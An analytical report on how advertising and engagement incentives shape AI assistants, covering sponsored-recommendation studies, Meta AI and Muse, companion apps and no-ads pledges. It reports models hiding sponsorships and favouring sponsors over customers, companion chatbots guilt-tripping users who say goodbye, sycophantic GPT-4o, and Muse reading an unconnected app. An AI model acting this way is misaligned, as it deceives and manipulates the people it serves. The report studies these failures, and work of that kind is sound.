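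### What a replication changed

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on ten open models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They confirmed that sponsorship instructions often work. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53%. But only three of the 12 models recommended it in more than half of trials, compared with 18 of Wu and colleagues' 23. The choice of models may explain much of this difference, since the studies had only two models in common.

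The exact rates also depend on which language model classifies the replies. Maier and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, used a language model for this. The open models' rate was 47% when GPT-4o classified the replies and 71% when GPT-4o-mini classified the same ones. The difference was even larger for concealed sponsorship, where the rate was 5% with one classifier and 33% with another. Claude's 98% in the table above is therefore less certain than it looks.

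Small technical mistakes can have even larger effects. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, a judge ran out of space before giving its verdict, and the sponsored rate came out at 4.7%. In another case, the judge could read a model's private reasoning and counted the words "Sponsoring Partners" there as telling the customer about the sponsorship. Measured concealment was therefore 3%, whereas Wu and colleagues had reported about 96%.

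Maier and colleagues also present their estimate of α for GPT-3.5, 0.81, as a close match to the 0.86 that Wu and colleagues reported with the original formula. The two figures may not be comparable, because Wu and colleagues' published values all lie between 0 and 1, as probabilities do, while Maier and colleagues' figure is an input to σ and corresponds to a probability of about 69%.

GPT-3.5 recommended the sponsored flight in 10% to 15% of trials when the customer had $500, and in 88% to 93% when the customer had $200,000. The instruction to favour a sponsor also affected its recommendations, but the size of the site's commission hardly did. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by five percentage points or less.

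The payday loan result also reappeared, in 200 of 200 trials with the OpenAI models and 958 of 1,000 with the open models. Maier and colleagues counted these by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned against payday loans would count as promoting them. They checked 30 replies by hand and estimated that such errors affected fewer than 2%. But 30 replies are too few to support that estimate, because even if none contained an error, the true rate could be near 10%.

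In the most practical part of their replication, Maier and colleagues tested what customers can do by adding one of four short requests to the customer's message.

| Request added by the customer | Sponsored recommendations, open models | Sponsored recommendations, OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
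| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The table may explain only part of the improvement. The request that worked best also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and on the open models that instruction alone worked nearly as well. A rule for choosing a flight mainly on price is easy to write, but it would be harder to write one for choosing the best mortgage adviser or laptop without leaving the model room to favor a sponsor.

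The remedy also fails if the travel site leaves the cheaper flight off the model's list, because a neutral table of the remaining flights would not include it. And people have to suspect a problem before they protect themselves. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the person in financial distress is in no position to compare offers, and think safety training is the only protection left for that person.

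### Whether people notice ads inside answers

Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an ebook using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly made a fifth of the books sponsored, without telling participants. People chose sponsored books nearly three times as often when a chatbot actively promoted them as when search results displayed them prominently.

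This is one of the experiments behind Qiu and Mei's point that people often miss such ads. In another, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), instructing a model to include ads lowered its scores by only about 2% on some standard tests, which suggests that poor answers wouldn't alert people to the ads either.

Influence that people don't notice isn't always harmful. Salvi and colleagues also gave participants a choice between keeping their book and taking a dollar. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* reports that the groups did not differ significantly in this choice. The chatbot changed which books people picked, but the experiment found no evidence that they valued those books less. Ebooks are cheap and many are enjoyable, so this result is weak evidence about loans or medical care.

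Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, collected 18,576 human judgments of answers that were identical except for where an ad appeared. People tended to prefer positions where the ad was less visible. When the ad carried a "Sponsored" label, their preference shifted towards the end of the answer, where ChatGPT puts its ads. Because participants compared versions side by side, the study doesn't show whether they would notice an ad unprompted. But a company that chose its ad format by users' preferences alone could end up with ads that users overlook.

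Software can find some of these ads. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained detectors on chatbot answers containing ads inserted by other models. They then changed the style of the ads, as an advertiser trying to avoid detection might. Models trained to locate the advertised product or brand remained largely reliable, but simpler programs, which would run more easily on a phone or laptop, often failed. All of these detectors look for ads in the text of an answer, so they would have much more trouble with an answer that left out a competitor or described its faults at greater length.

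Shopping agents add another step between the ad and the person. Columbia Business School reports an experiment in which agents chose products marked "Sponsored" less often than the same products without the mark. This suggests that models don't favour advertisers unless someone tells them to, but agents can only avoid sponsored products that are labelled.

Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, looked for real ads in the outside services that agents use, such as product search tools. In November 2026 they found evidence of ads on 0.57% of the 101,363 services they could connect to. Only 9.3% of the ads they examined had an explicit sponsored label. The person using the agent sees that label only if the agent's model passes it on, and Wu and colleagues found that models often leave such information out.

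### A model's own principles as a safeguard

Developers train models to follow principles such as being honest and avoiding harm, and this training can protect customers by outweighing the instructions of the company using the model. The best evidence is Claude 4.5 Opus, which almost never promoted payday lenders, although it received the same encouragement to do so as the other models. When Wu and colleagues told models to serve only the booking site, most recommended the sponsored flight more often, but Claude without extended reasoning recommended it much less often than it had before.

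Claude did not protect users consistently. It almost never praised the sponsored flight above the one the customer had asked for, but it nearly always failed to mention the sponsorship. It also recommended a paid study service in 25% of conversations where it had already solved the person's maths problem. Its training seems to have protected people better from an obviously dangerous product than from an undisclosed conflict of interest. This is an inference from its behaviour, since Wu and colleagues did not examine how Anthropic had trained it.

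Not all models lean towards the customer. GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsored flight in more than 90% of trials, even when its instructions were to serve only the customer. But in Maier and colleagues' test, the same kind of instruction reduced GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%. A travel site that wanted to put its customers first would have to test whether its instructions worked.

A model can't refuse every commercial instruction, because many are legitimate. A shoe shop's assistant, for example, should be able to recommend the shop's own shoes. Developers also train models to give the system prompt priority over users' messages, partly so that users can't talk a model out of its safety rules. Maier and colleagues point out that this priority also makes a sponsor's instructions effective. Of their 12 models, gpt-oss-120b, which is good at following instructions, was the most resistant to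 a customer's request to disregard the sponsorship.

The law requires human agents to be loyal to the people they act for. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that buys an item within the user's budget but chooses a more expensive seller because its company has a deal with that seller. The user may never know that a better price was available. An agent that follows a company's secret instructions in this way risks breaching its duty of loyalty, even though it has been helpful. A similar rule for models could let a company promote its products but require the model to disclose any payment and never act against the user's interests. Most of the models in Wu and colleagues' tests would have failed the disclosure requirement.

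These principles constrain the company that trains a model less than a company that rents it, such as a travel site, because the developer can change the principles as well as the instructions. The developer can also weaken them by accident. Williams and colleagues took a Llama model that had already had safety training and rewarded it for users' approval, and a few rounds undid much of that training. OpenAI had published guidance against sycophancy but still released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

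Williams and colleagues also had the trained therapist model write out its reasoning, and it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A principle such as "act in the user's interest" can therefore still appear in a model's reasoning after training has changed what the model does, much as a company can keep a rule's name while narrowing its scope. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches an answer, so the result doesn't prove that the model had adopted a new idea of well-being.

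One advantage of trained principles over a company's internal goals is that outsiders can test them. Anyone with access to a model can place it in a scenario with a sponsor and a vulnerable customer and record what it recommends, as Wu and colleagues did. Researchers could repeat the test on each new version to see whether the model favours sponsors more as its developer relies more on advertising. But they would be testing the model under their own instructions, and only the company knows what instructions it uses in its product.

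## Meta AI and companion apps: assistants from businesses built on engagement

Meta added its assistant, Meta AI, to apps that already made their money from advertising, whereas OpenAI added ads to an assistant that people already used. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to help choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook, Instagram and its other apps. Meta (2025) announced the change in October, when more than a billion people a month were using the chatbot. Its example was someone who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots.

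### Which conversations Meta uses

Meta says it does not choose ads using what people tell Meta AI about their religion, politics, health, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity, philosophical beliefs or union membership. This is better than OpenAI's launch rule in one respect, because it also covers the ads people see later.

Meta's list of seven subjects, though, omits grief, loneliness, relationship distress and serious money trouble, all of which OpenAI's current placement rule covers. If someone tells Meta AI that she can't pay the rent since her divorce, the exclusion doesn't clearly protect what she said. The wording also mentions only ads, while the policy covers posts and videos as well. Meta has promised not to use a conversation about depression to show someone ads, but the text doesn't rule out using it to fill his feed with posts about depression.

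Meta introduced the policy in "most regions", and news reports at the time named the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea as the exceptions. Elsewhere, Meta points people to its existing controls over ads and feeds, but its announcement mentions no setting that keeps conversations out of ad selection altogether. Conversations on WhatsApp don't affect what people see in Meta's other apps unless they have linked their accounts.

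Meta can therefore earn money from a conversation without putting an ad in it, because knowing more about what people want raises the price of the ads it shows elsewhere. This makes longer and more revealing conversations more valuable, and Roytburg (2025) reported an expert's warning that the next step would be chatbots designed to keep people talking. But there is little public evidence that Meta has acted on this incentive. When its engineers trained Meta AI to earn more heart reactions, the chatbot asked fewer follow-up questions.

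### The chatbot standards that Reuters disclosed

Meta's rules on what its chatbots may say were confidential until August 2025, when Reuters obtained a document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages set out which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. These included romantic or sensual conversations with children, false medical information, and help arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* noted that "acceptable" replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

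Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children, the company removed them and said that including them had been an error, according to Global News, which carried the Reuters report. Markey, a US senator who had already urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots, found this inexplicable, since Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had reportedly approved the document. A charitable explanation is that each department checked only its own part of a very long document, which could explain the approval but not why someone wrote the passages.

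Meta then blocked its chatbots from discussing self-harm and romance with teenagers, and limited teenagers to characters focused on education and creativity. The Decoder (2025) reported that spokesperson Stephanie Otway admitted the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new measures "interim changes". Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, complained that Meta had retracted the rules only once they became public, and the timing supports him.

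It is less clear whether Meta wrote permissive rules to raise engagement. Reuters also reported that Zuckerberg had told managers he was unhappy that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. That would suggest a commercial motive, but the account comes from anonymous sources and doesn't mention the passage about children.

An employee who trained a chatbot to flirt with a 13-year-old would have been following Meta's rules, whereas in the failures described so far, someone had to repeal, narrow or bypass a rule. Parents couldn't object to Meta's rules because they had never seen them, but OpenAI's critics could compare its flattering GPT-4o update with the published Model Spec. Willison (2025) found Meta's confidentiality understandable but frustrating, because documents like this are among the best guides to how a chatbot will behave.

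### Muse, an agent paid by the sale

Meta chose a different business model for Muse, a personal agent it launched in the United States on 8 September 2026. Muse can browse the web, send email, book travel and buy things. It is only for people aged 18 and over, according to Japan Today's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse; emphasizes safety and privacy*. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up by 21 October, and a quarter of them used it daily. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that they used it most often for shopping and that the average purchase was over $200.

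Muse is free for most people, and heavy users can subscribe. Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, but it hasn't published the amount. 李 reports in *高管揭示Meta AI订阅变现新路* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that Muse has no ads and that Meta has no plans to introduce any. That statement describes Meta's current intentions and doesn't bind the company. Altman's "last resort" remark about ads in ChatGPT was also nonbinding, and it held for less than two years.

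In *Muse's mission*, Reece (2026) welcomed the model, arguing that social networks that sell ads will always favour engagement and that a fee on sales avoids some of that problem. The fee gives Meta less reason to keep people talking but more reason to keep them buying. Zuckerberg says Meta's existing apps earn several hundred dollars a year from each American user, and he expects Muse to earn more. If the fee were 3%, a $200 purchase would bring in $6, and Meta would need 50 such purchases a year from one person to collect $300.

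The fee also makes some sellers more valuable to Meta than others. Suppose Muse finds the same pushchair at two shops, and only the more expensive one pays Meta a fee. The announcement, *Introducing Muse*, contains several rules, but none about how Muse should choose between the two shops.

| Meta's rule for Muse | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|
| Muse doesn't share conversations, or data on the person's virtual computer, with Meta's ad systems | What shops tell Meta about Muse's visits |
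| Muse asks before it makes a purchase or sends an email | How it picked the seller |
| People choose which apps Muse connects to and how much access it gets | Which permissions are on by default |
| People can opt out of having their interactions used to train Meta's models | What happens to the data of people who never opt out |

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) makes the first of these promises explicitly, and the promise is much stronger than the policy for Meta AI. But it may not keep Muse's shopping out of Meta's ads. *Meta's Muse can skip ads yet still shape Instagram ads, MBI argues* (Rijo, 2026) summarises an argument from the newsletter MBI Deep Dives that Muse may never need ads, because its visits to shops can inform the ads people see on Facebook and Instagram. Many online shops already send Meta information about their visitors and sales to target their ads. If Muse buys a pushchair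 with a customer's email address, the shop could report the sale to Meta in the usual way. The customer would then see ads for baby clothes on Instagram, even though Muse had shared nothing with the ad systems.

That would be a clear example of a bypass, but so far it is only one analyst's argument, and the newsletter carries a warning that the writer's investments may bias it. Researchers could test it by having Muse shop for unusual products from new accounts, then comparing how often related ads appear on Instagram for those accounts and for accounts that bought nothing.

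People also have to know which Meta product they are using. Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026) reported that Meta's privacy policy lets the company use data shared through the app to target ads, including data from business Google accounts. A small business owner might reasonably assume that two Meta AI products treat her email the same way.

The rule on access to apps has already had problems. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted behaviour by Muse, according to Japan Today's *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*. One post described Muse reminding an employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she had never connected to it. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Reuters reproduced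 the problem with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group. Muse also gave another employee two bank balances that weren't his, though Reuters couldn't establish whether they belonged to real customers or Muse had invented them.

Meta called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant, which is hard to reconcile with a permission that is on by default. None of this suggests that Meta wanted the data for advertising, and a rushed launch would explain it just as well. The New York Times reported that Zuckerberg released Muse despite internal safety concerns because he feared falling behind a start-up called Instinct. A Meta spokesperson denied that Instinct had changed the company's plans and said that earlier delays had helped get the product right, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Zuckerberg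 ignorou riscos de segurança para acelerar lançamento do Muse, diz jornal* (2026).

### How companion apps earn money from attachment

Companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai offer friendship, romance or emotional support from a chatbot character. They make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and, in some cases, ads. Users can leave an assistant once it has finished a task, but a companion app sells the relationship itself, so it loses a customer when a user no longer needs that relationship.

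A companion app earns more from each subscriber if attachment keeps them subscribed longer. If a subscriber pays m dollars a month and a share c of subscribers cancels each month, the average subscriber pays a total of m ÷ c dollars before leaving. At a hypothetical $10 a month and 20% cancellation rate, that is $50. If stronger attachment cut the rate to 10%, it would be $100, with no change in price or sign-ups. Companion apps lose many of their users over time, so they have a lot to gain from strengthening attachment.

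Attachment can be good for users too. Earlier research by De Freitas and others found that AI companions reduce loneliness. But attachment also makes people vulnerable to the company's decisions. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, some users had reactions that resembled grief.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied the moment when a user says goodbye, which is when the app's interests and the user's most obviously diverge. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% of the conversations contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

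They then tested six popular apps. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and said it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times for each app and classified the replies. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back.

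| App | Manipulative replies | Carried ads? | Sold premium extras? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

De Freitas and colleagues report an average of 37.4% for the first five apps. Including Flourish lowers it to 31.2%. The two worst apps carried ads, but so did Chai, the best of the five, so advertising alone doesn't explain the differences.

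The test also doesn't show that the companies designed these replies. On several of the apps, users create the characters, so a character such as a jealous vampire may cling to people because a user wrote him that way. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether the behaviour came from training, developers' instructions or somewhere else. Even so, a company that tracks how long people stay would have little commercial reason to remove the behaviour.

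To find out whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes, say goodbye, and then choose whether to leave or stay. The chatbot answered each goodbye either neutrally or with one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the results of both experiments.

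| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Extra time in the chat | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hinted at one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabbed the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demanded an answer | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complained that the user was leaving already | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Said it existed only for the user | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |

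All five replies kept people in the conversation longer. Some stayed out of curiosity, some out of anger and many out of politeness, rather than enjoyment. About three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave. One participant answered the chatbot's messages about fearing abandonment by reassuring it, "You have been more than enough".

The hint kept people talking longest and, unlike the cruder replies, didn't make them significantly more likely to want to quit. This weakens the argument that a company will treat users well for fear of losing them. That fear should discourage a company from having its chatbot pretend to grab people's arms, but it gives the company no reason to stop using the hint.

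The effects were small in absolute terms, at most about 80 extra seconds. People also had an obvious reason to answer a chatbot that promised one more thing, and they were paid participants, not lonely users. In a third experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes as after 15. None of the experiments followed people for weeks, so they can't show whether such replies bring users back or slowly drive them away.

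### Character.AI's restrictions on minors

Character.AI gave up its teenage users altogether, but only after families had sued it. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide after months of conversations with one of the company's characters. Two Texas families sued that December, and within days the company announced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers. More families sued in September 2025.

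On 29 October 2025, a year after Garcia's suit, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators about how such chats affect teenagers, even when content filters work. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

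The ban cost Character.AI some business. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said minors made up less than 10% of its users, though their share of the time spent on the app may have been larger. Their share of subscription revenue was probably smaller, since teenagers have less money. In return, the company could expect fewer lawsuits and less trouble with regulators. It went further than Meta, which kept its chatbots open to teenagers after the Reuters disclosure, but it acted when keeping teenagers had become expensive.

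xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has moved towards both kinds of revenue. It added animated companions to its Grok chatbot in July 2025, and the following month Musk told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. That plan concerned Grok's ordinary answers, not the companions, and De Freitas and colleagues didn't test xAI's characters.

### Did companies with fewer principles behave worse?

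Flourish, a wellness app that produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, is the best evidence that a company's aims matter. It is run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose. But Flourish is only one app, and it had no ads or premium extras to sell, so the test can't separate the effect of its principles from the effect of having no commercial motive.

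Among the larger companies, published principles are a poor guide to behaviour. OpenAI already had written guidance against flattery when it released a flattering model. Its GPT-5.1 also suggested payday lenders about as readily as Grok did. Meta's leaked standards were worse than anything in OpenAI's published rules, but it isn't fair to compare a confidential document with a public one.

OpenAI corrected itself faster than the others. It withdrew the flattering ChatGPT update within days, while Character.AI took a year to stop open-ended chats with minors, and Meta removed its rule on romantic role-play only when a reporter asked about it. OpenAI's published principles may have helped, since they gave its staff and critics a standard to cite. Visibility is at least as good an explanation, because millions of people could see that ChatGPT was flattering them, while few people outside Meta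 knew what its standards allowed.

A fairer comparison would give every company the same test. The farewell test would be easy to repeat on ChatGPT, Claude, Meta AI and Grok's companions, and the results might not match the companies' business models. The version of Meta AI that engineers trained on heart reactions sometimes said goodbye to people who were still talking, which is the opposite of the companion apps' fault.

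## Pledges to carry no advertising: WhatsApp, Claude and others

A company could avoid many of these conflicts by refusing to sell ads. The messaging app WhatsApp carried none for 16 years, 11 of them under Facebook's ownership. Jan Koum and Brian Acton launched it in 2009 after leaving Yahoo, where their work had included selling ads. Fortune (2025) reports that users paid $1 a year after a free first year. According to one of WhatsApp's investors, Koum kept a note from Acton taped to his desk that read "No Ads! No Games! No Gimmicks!"

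Koum explained the policy in a 2012 statement, which Mother Jones' *WhatsApp, Bought by Facebook for $19 Billion, Promotes a Radical Anti-Corporate Message* (2014) reprinted. People who had just downloaded the app saw a page that linked to the statement, so the pledge was part of what WhatsApp offered them. Koum disliked ads and also objected to what selling them does to a company. In a passage quoted by the blogger John Gruber (2025), he wrote that at every company that sells ads, much of the engineering team spends its day "tuning data mining" and writing better code to collect personal data.

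### WhatsApp under Facebook

In February 2014, Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion. WhatsApp then had 450 million users, according to TechCentral's *WhatsApp founders hated ads*, so Facebook paid about $42 per user. Even if every user had paid the $1 annual subscription fee, it would have taken 42 years to bring in that much. Facebook may have bought WhatsApp partly to keep it away from competitors, but the price also gave it good reason to look for more revenue.

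The privacy group EPIC (2014) asked the FTC to block the sale, warning that Facebook absorbs user data from the companies it buys. Koum replied in a blog post that March. According to the trade site Netimperative, he dismissed talk of changes to WhatsApp's privacy policies as "careless and inaccurate" and said he would not have agreed to the sale if it had meant changing the app's core policies.

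In January 2016, WhatsApp dropped its subscription fee. The company had nearly a billion users and said that collecting a dollar from each had become too difficult because many had no debit or credit card, Fortune (2016) reported. That reason is believable, but dropping the fee left WhatsApp with a promise not to sell ads and no user fees as an alternative source of revenue.

That August, WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and other information with Facebook, which could use it to target ads. *WhatsApp data sharing with Facebook* (Griffin, 2016) explains users' anger by contrasting the decision with the 2012 statement. WhatsApp still carried no ads, so the pledge appeared intact to anyone who checked the app. But its users' data could now help Facebook sell ads elsewhere, so the decision bypassed the pledge in the kind of way EPIC had warned about.

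The change also led to a fine in Europe. When the European Commission reviewed the purchase in 2014, Facebook said it could not reliably match people's WhatsApp and Facebook accounts automatically. The Commission later found that this had already been technically possible and that Facebook's staff knew it. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million, less than 1% of what the company had paid for WhatsApp, for giving misleading information. Facebook said the errors had been unintentional. The Commission left its approval of the purchase in place.

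Acton left in September 2017 and told Forbes a year later that he had disagreed with Facebook over its plans to make money from WhatsApp, including through targeted ads. The founders' contract let them collect all their remaining shares early if Facebook began making money from WhatsApp without their consent. Acton tried to use this clause, but Facebook's lawyers argued that the company was only exploring the idea, and he gave up about $850 million by leaving when he did. The clause might have made ads more expensive for Facebook, but it gave WhatsApp's users no rights and had no effect after the founders left. Koum announced his departure in April 2018, after clashes over data and encryption, according to the Washington Post.

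In June 2025, Meta put ads in WhatsApp's Status feature, where people post photos and videos that disappear. It also let businesses pay to promote their Channels, which broadcast updates to followers. Private conversations stayed free of ads, so Meta had narrowed the rule from the whole app to its most important part. The technology writer M.G. Siegler expects the ads to spread because, in his view, such changes only go in one direction. He also noticed that Koum's statement against advertising was still on WhatsApp's blog.

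WhatsApp's pledge to carry no ads lasted eleven years, a long time under an owner that earns nearly all its money from them. Users got most of what Koum had promised about keeping ads off the screen, but much less of what he had promised about their data. Quartz's *WhatsApp’s anti-ad philosophy is really a broad new vision for mobile* reported that he said in 2014 that advertising in WhatsApp would be "a very wrong thing to do". Nothing suggests he was insincere, but he was about to sell the company and, with it, the power to decide whether it carried ads.

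### Anthropic's pledge and its reasons

In February 2026, shortly before ChatGPT's first ads appeared, Anthropic promised in *Claude is a space to think* that "Claude will remain ad-free". One reason it gave was that people tell an assistant more than they would type into a search box. It said an "appreciable portion" of conversations with Claude are sensitive or deeply personal, but gave no figure. Another reason was that developers still don't fully understand how the goals they set for a model shape its behaviour, so training one in a business built on ads could have unpredictable results. Meta's engineers had already seen something similar when they rewarded their chatbot for getting hearts from users and it learned to say goodbye too often.

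Anthropic argues mainly from incentives, using the example of a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress and habits, while one with ads would also have to consider whether it could sell the user something. This was an odd example to use against OpenAI in February, when OpenAI was promising to keep ads away from health topics. OpenAI stopped blocking those ads by default in April, so an ordinary question about sleep has probably been eligible for ads since then, although OpenAI's rules still forbid ads from influencing the answer.

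Anthropic also argued that advertising incentives "tend to expand over time" as a company builds them into revenue targets and product development. Google's fading ad labels and OpenAI's April revision both fit that pattern. Google's ban on selling search positions is a counterexample, but Google had many other ways to raise ad revenue while keeping the ban.

Anthropic acknowledged that ads users choose to see might avoid some of these problems, and that other companies "might reasonably reach different conclusions". But it also bought Super Bowl commercials mocking the idea of ads in AI conversations, and PPC Land described them as a direct attack on OpenAI's business decisions.

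### The dispute over access

Altman replied on 4 February, calling the commercials funny but "clearly dishonest" because they showed ads of a kind that OpenAI's principles forbid. He was right about the principles. A viewer could have concluded that ChatGPT would slip advertisers' products into its advice, which answer independence rules out. But the commercials also raised a legitimate worry, because users can't check whether OpenAI keeps that promise.

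His second objection was that Anthropic sells "an expensive product to rich people", while OpenAI offers ChatGPT to everyone. He added that ChatGPT had more free users in Texas alone than Claude had users in the whole country, according to PPC Land. That may have been true in February, but it is doubtful for 2026 as a whole. Emarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude weekly that year, against 30% for ChatGPT. Texas has about 9% of the US population, so Texans who use ChatGPT would make up less than 3% of the country's internet users. Altman's main point would still hold, because ChatGPT's audience would be more than five times as large as Claude's.

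The objection about access is serious. In Ji and colleagues' model, ads can make it worthwhile to serve people whom a subscription business would leave out, and Hitzig accepted this point when she resigned from OpenAI.

Anthropic answers that it has a free version of Claude and invests in smaller models to keep it good. It has also brought AI tools and training to educators in more than 60 countries and gives nonprofits a large discount. The education and nonprofit programmes are useful, but they reach people Anthropic has selected, whereas ads can help pay for anyone who opens the app. Anthropic said in February that it might consider cheaper subscriptions and regional prices. At the end of November, Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* listed Free, Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans, with nothing between Free and Pro.

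### What the pledge covers

Anthropic pledges, in fairly precise wording, that users won't see sponsored links next to their conversations with Claude, that advertisers won't influence its responses, and that Claude won't include product placements users didn't ask for. The table compares these forms of advertising with other ways Anthropic or its customers could earn money from Claude.

| Source of revenue | Does the pledge rule it out? |
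|---|---|
| Ads beside a conversation with Claude | Yes |
| Payments to mention a product in Claude's answers | Yes |
| Sales of user data to advertisers | Anthropic says it doesn't want to do this |
| A commission when Claude buys something at the user's request | Not explicitly |
| Sponsored recommendations in another company's product that runs on Claude | Apparently not |
| Higher bills from longer answers or more steps | No |

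Commissions could become the most important gap. Anthropic is interested in having Claude handle purchases and bookings from start to finish, and it requires the user, not an advertiser, to initiate any dealings with outside companies. That rule doesn't cover which shop Claude should choose when only one of them pays Anthropic a commission. OpenAI's principles and Meta's rules for Muse leave the same gap. Anthropic wrote that Claude's only incentive today is to give a helpful answer, and added, "We'd like to preserve that", which is a weaker commitment than its promise about ads.

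The pledge also seems to cover only Anthropic's own products. A travel site that runs its chatbot on Claude can still tell it to favour sponsors, and in Wu and colleagues' tests Claude sometimes did. People using such a site might not know that the chatbot runs on Claude, and the pledge would be of little use to them even if they did.

Anthropic's pledge to keep advertising out of Claude leaves room for a change: "Should we need to revisit this approach, we'll be transparent about our reasons." The company has promised to explain any change, but not to give users advance notice or a say in it. OpenAI made a comparable pledge about one part of its own plan, saying that it would always offer an ad-free paid option.

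### Engagement without ads

OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can be tempted to optimise for engagement even without ads. Return visits helped the flattering HH version of GPT-4o win its test before ChatGPT had any ads. Anthropic presented this temptation as something that ads would introduce, but its subscriptions give it a similar reason to want people to come back.

The February statement contains no equivalent of OpenAI's rule against optimising for time spent. The nearest thing is Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have and guides the model's training. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage them to rely on it when that isn't in their interest. The company wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted person who cares about them, because the contact does them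 good and not because they feel compelled.

That describes the goal better than a limit on time spent, since a long conversation can be useful and a short one can be manipulative, but it is harder to check. The constitution covers how Claude should behave, but not which metrics Anthropic's staff follow or which version they release after an A/B test. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy just as clearly, but OpenAI still released HH. No comparable failure at Anthropic has become public, though its internal goals for return visits aren't public either.

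Usage fees create another conflict. If Claude can fix a bug in 20 steps or in 30, and each step costs the customer the same, the longer route raises the bill by half. A business that pays by use can see its bill, compare it with what a competitor charges and switch, so it is much better protected than a person who doesn't know that an ad influenced an answer. But it may struggle to tell which steps were necessary.

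A flat subscription creates the opposite incentive, to limit heavy use. Customers have sued Anthropic over how it sold its Max plan, which it advertised as offering "5x or 20x more usage". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*, described how a US judge in November dismissed some of the claims and let key ones proceed. The judge has not found that Anthropic misled anyone, but the case shows that a company can come into conflict with its users over money even if it sells no ads.

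### How much the pledge costs Anthropic

Anthropic had kept its pledge as of late November 2026. On 26 October it filed to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) found no ad tier, sponsored answer or other advertising product in the filing. The company's revenue came from usage fees and subscriptions, and reached $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. A month after the filing, Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* reported that the company still ruled out ads in Claude, though its share sale and financial commitments might test that position.

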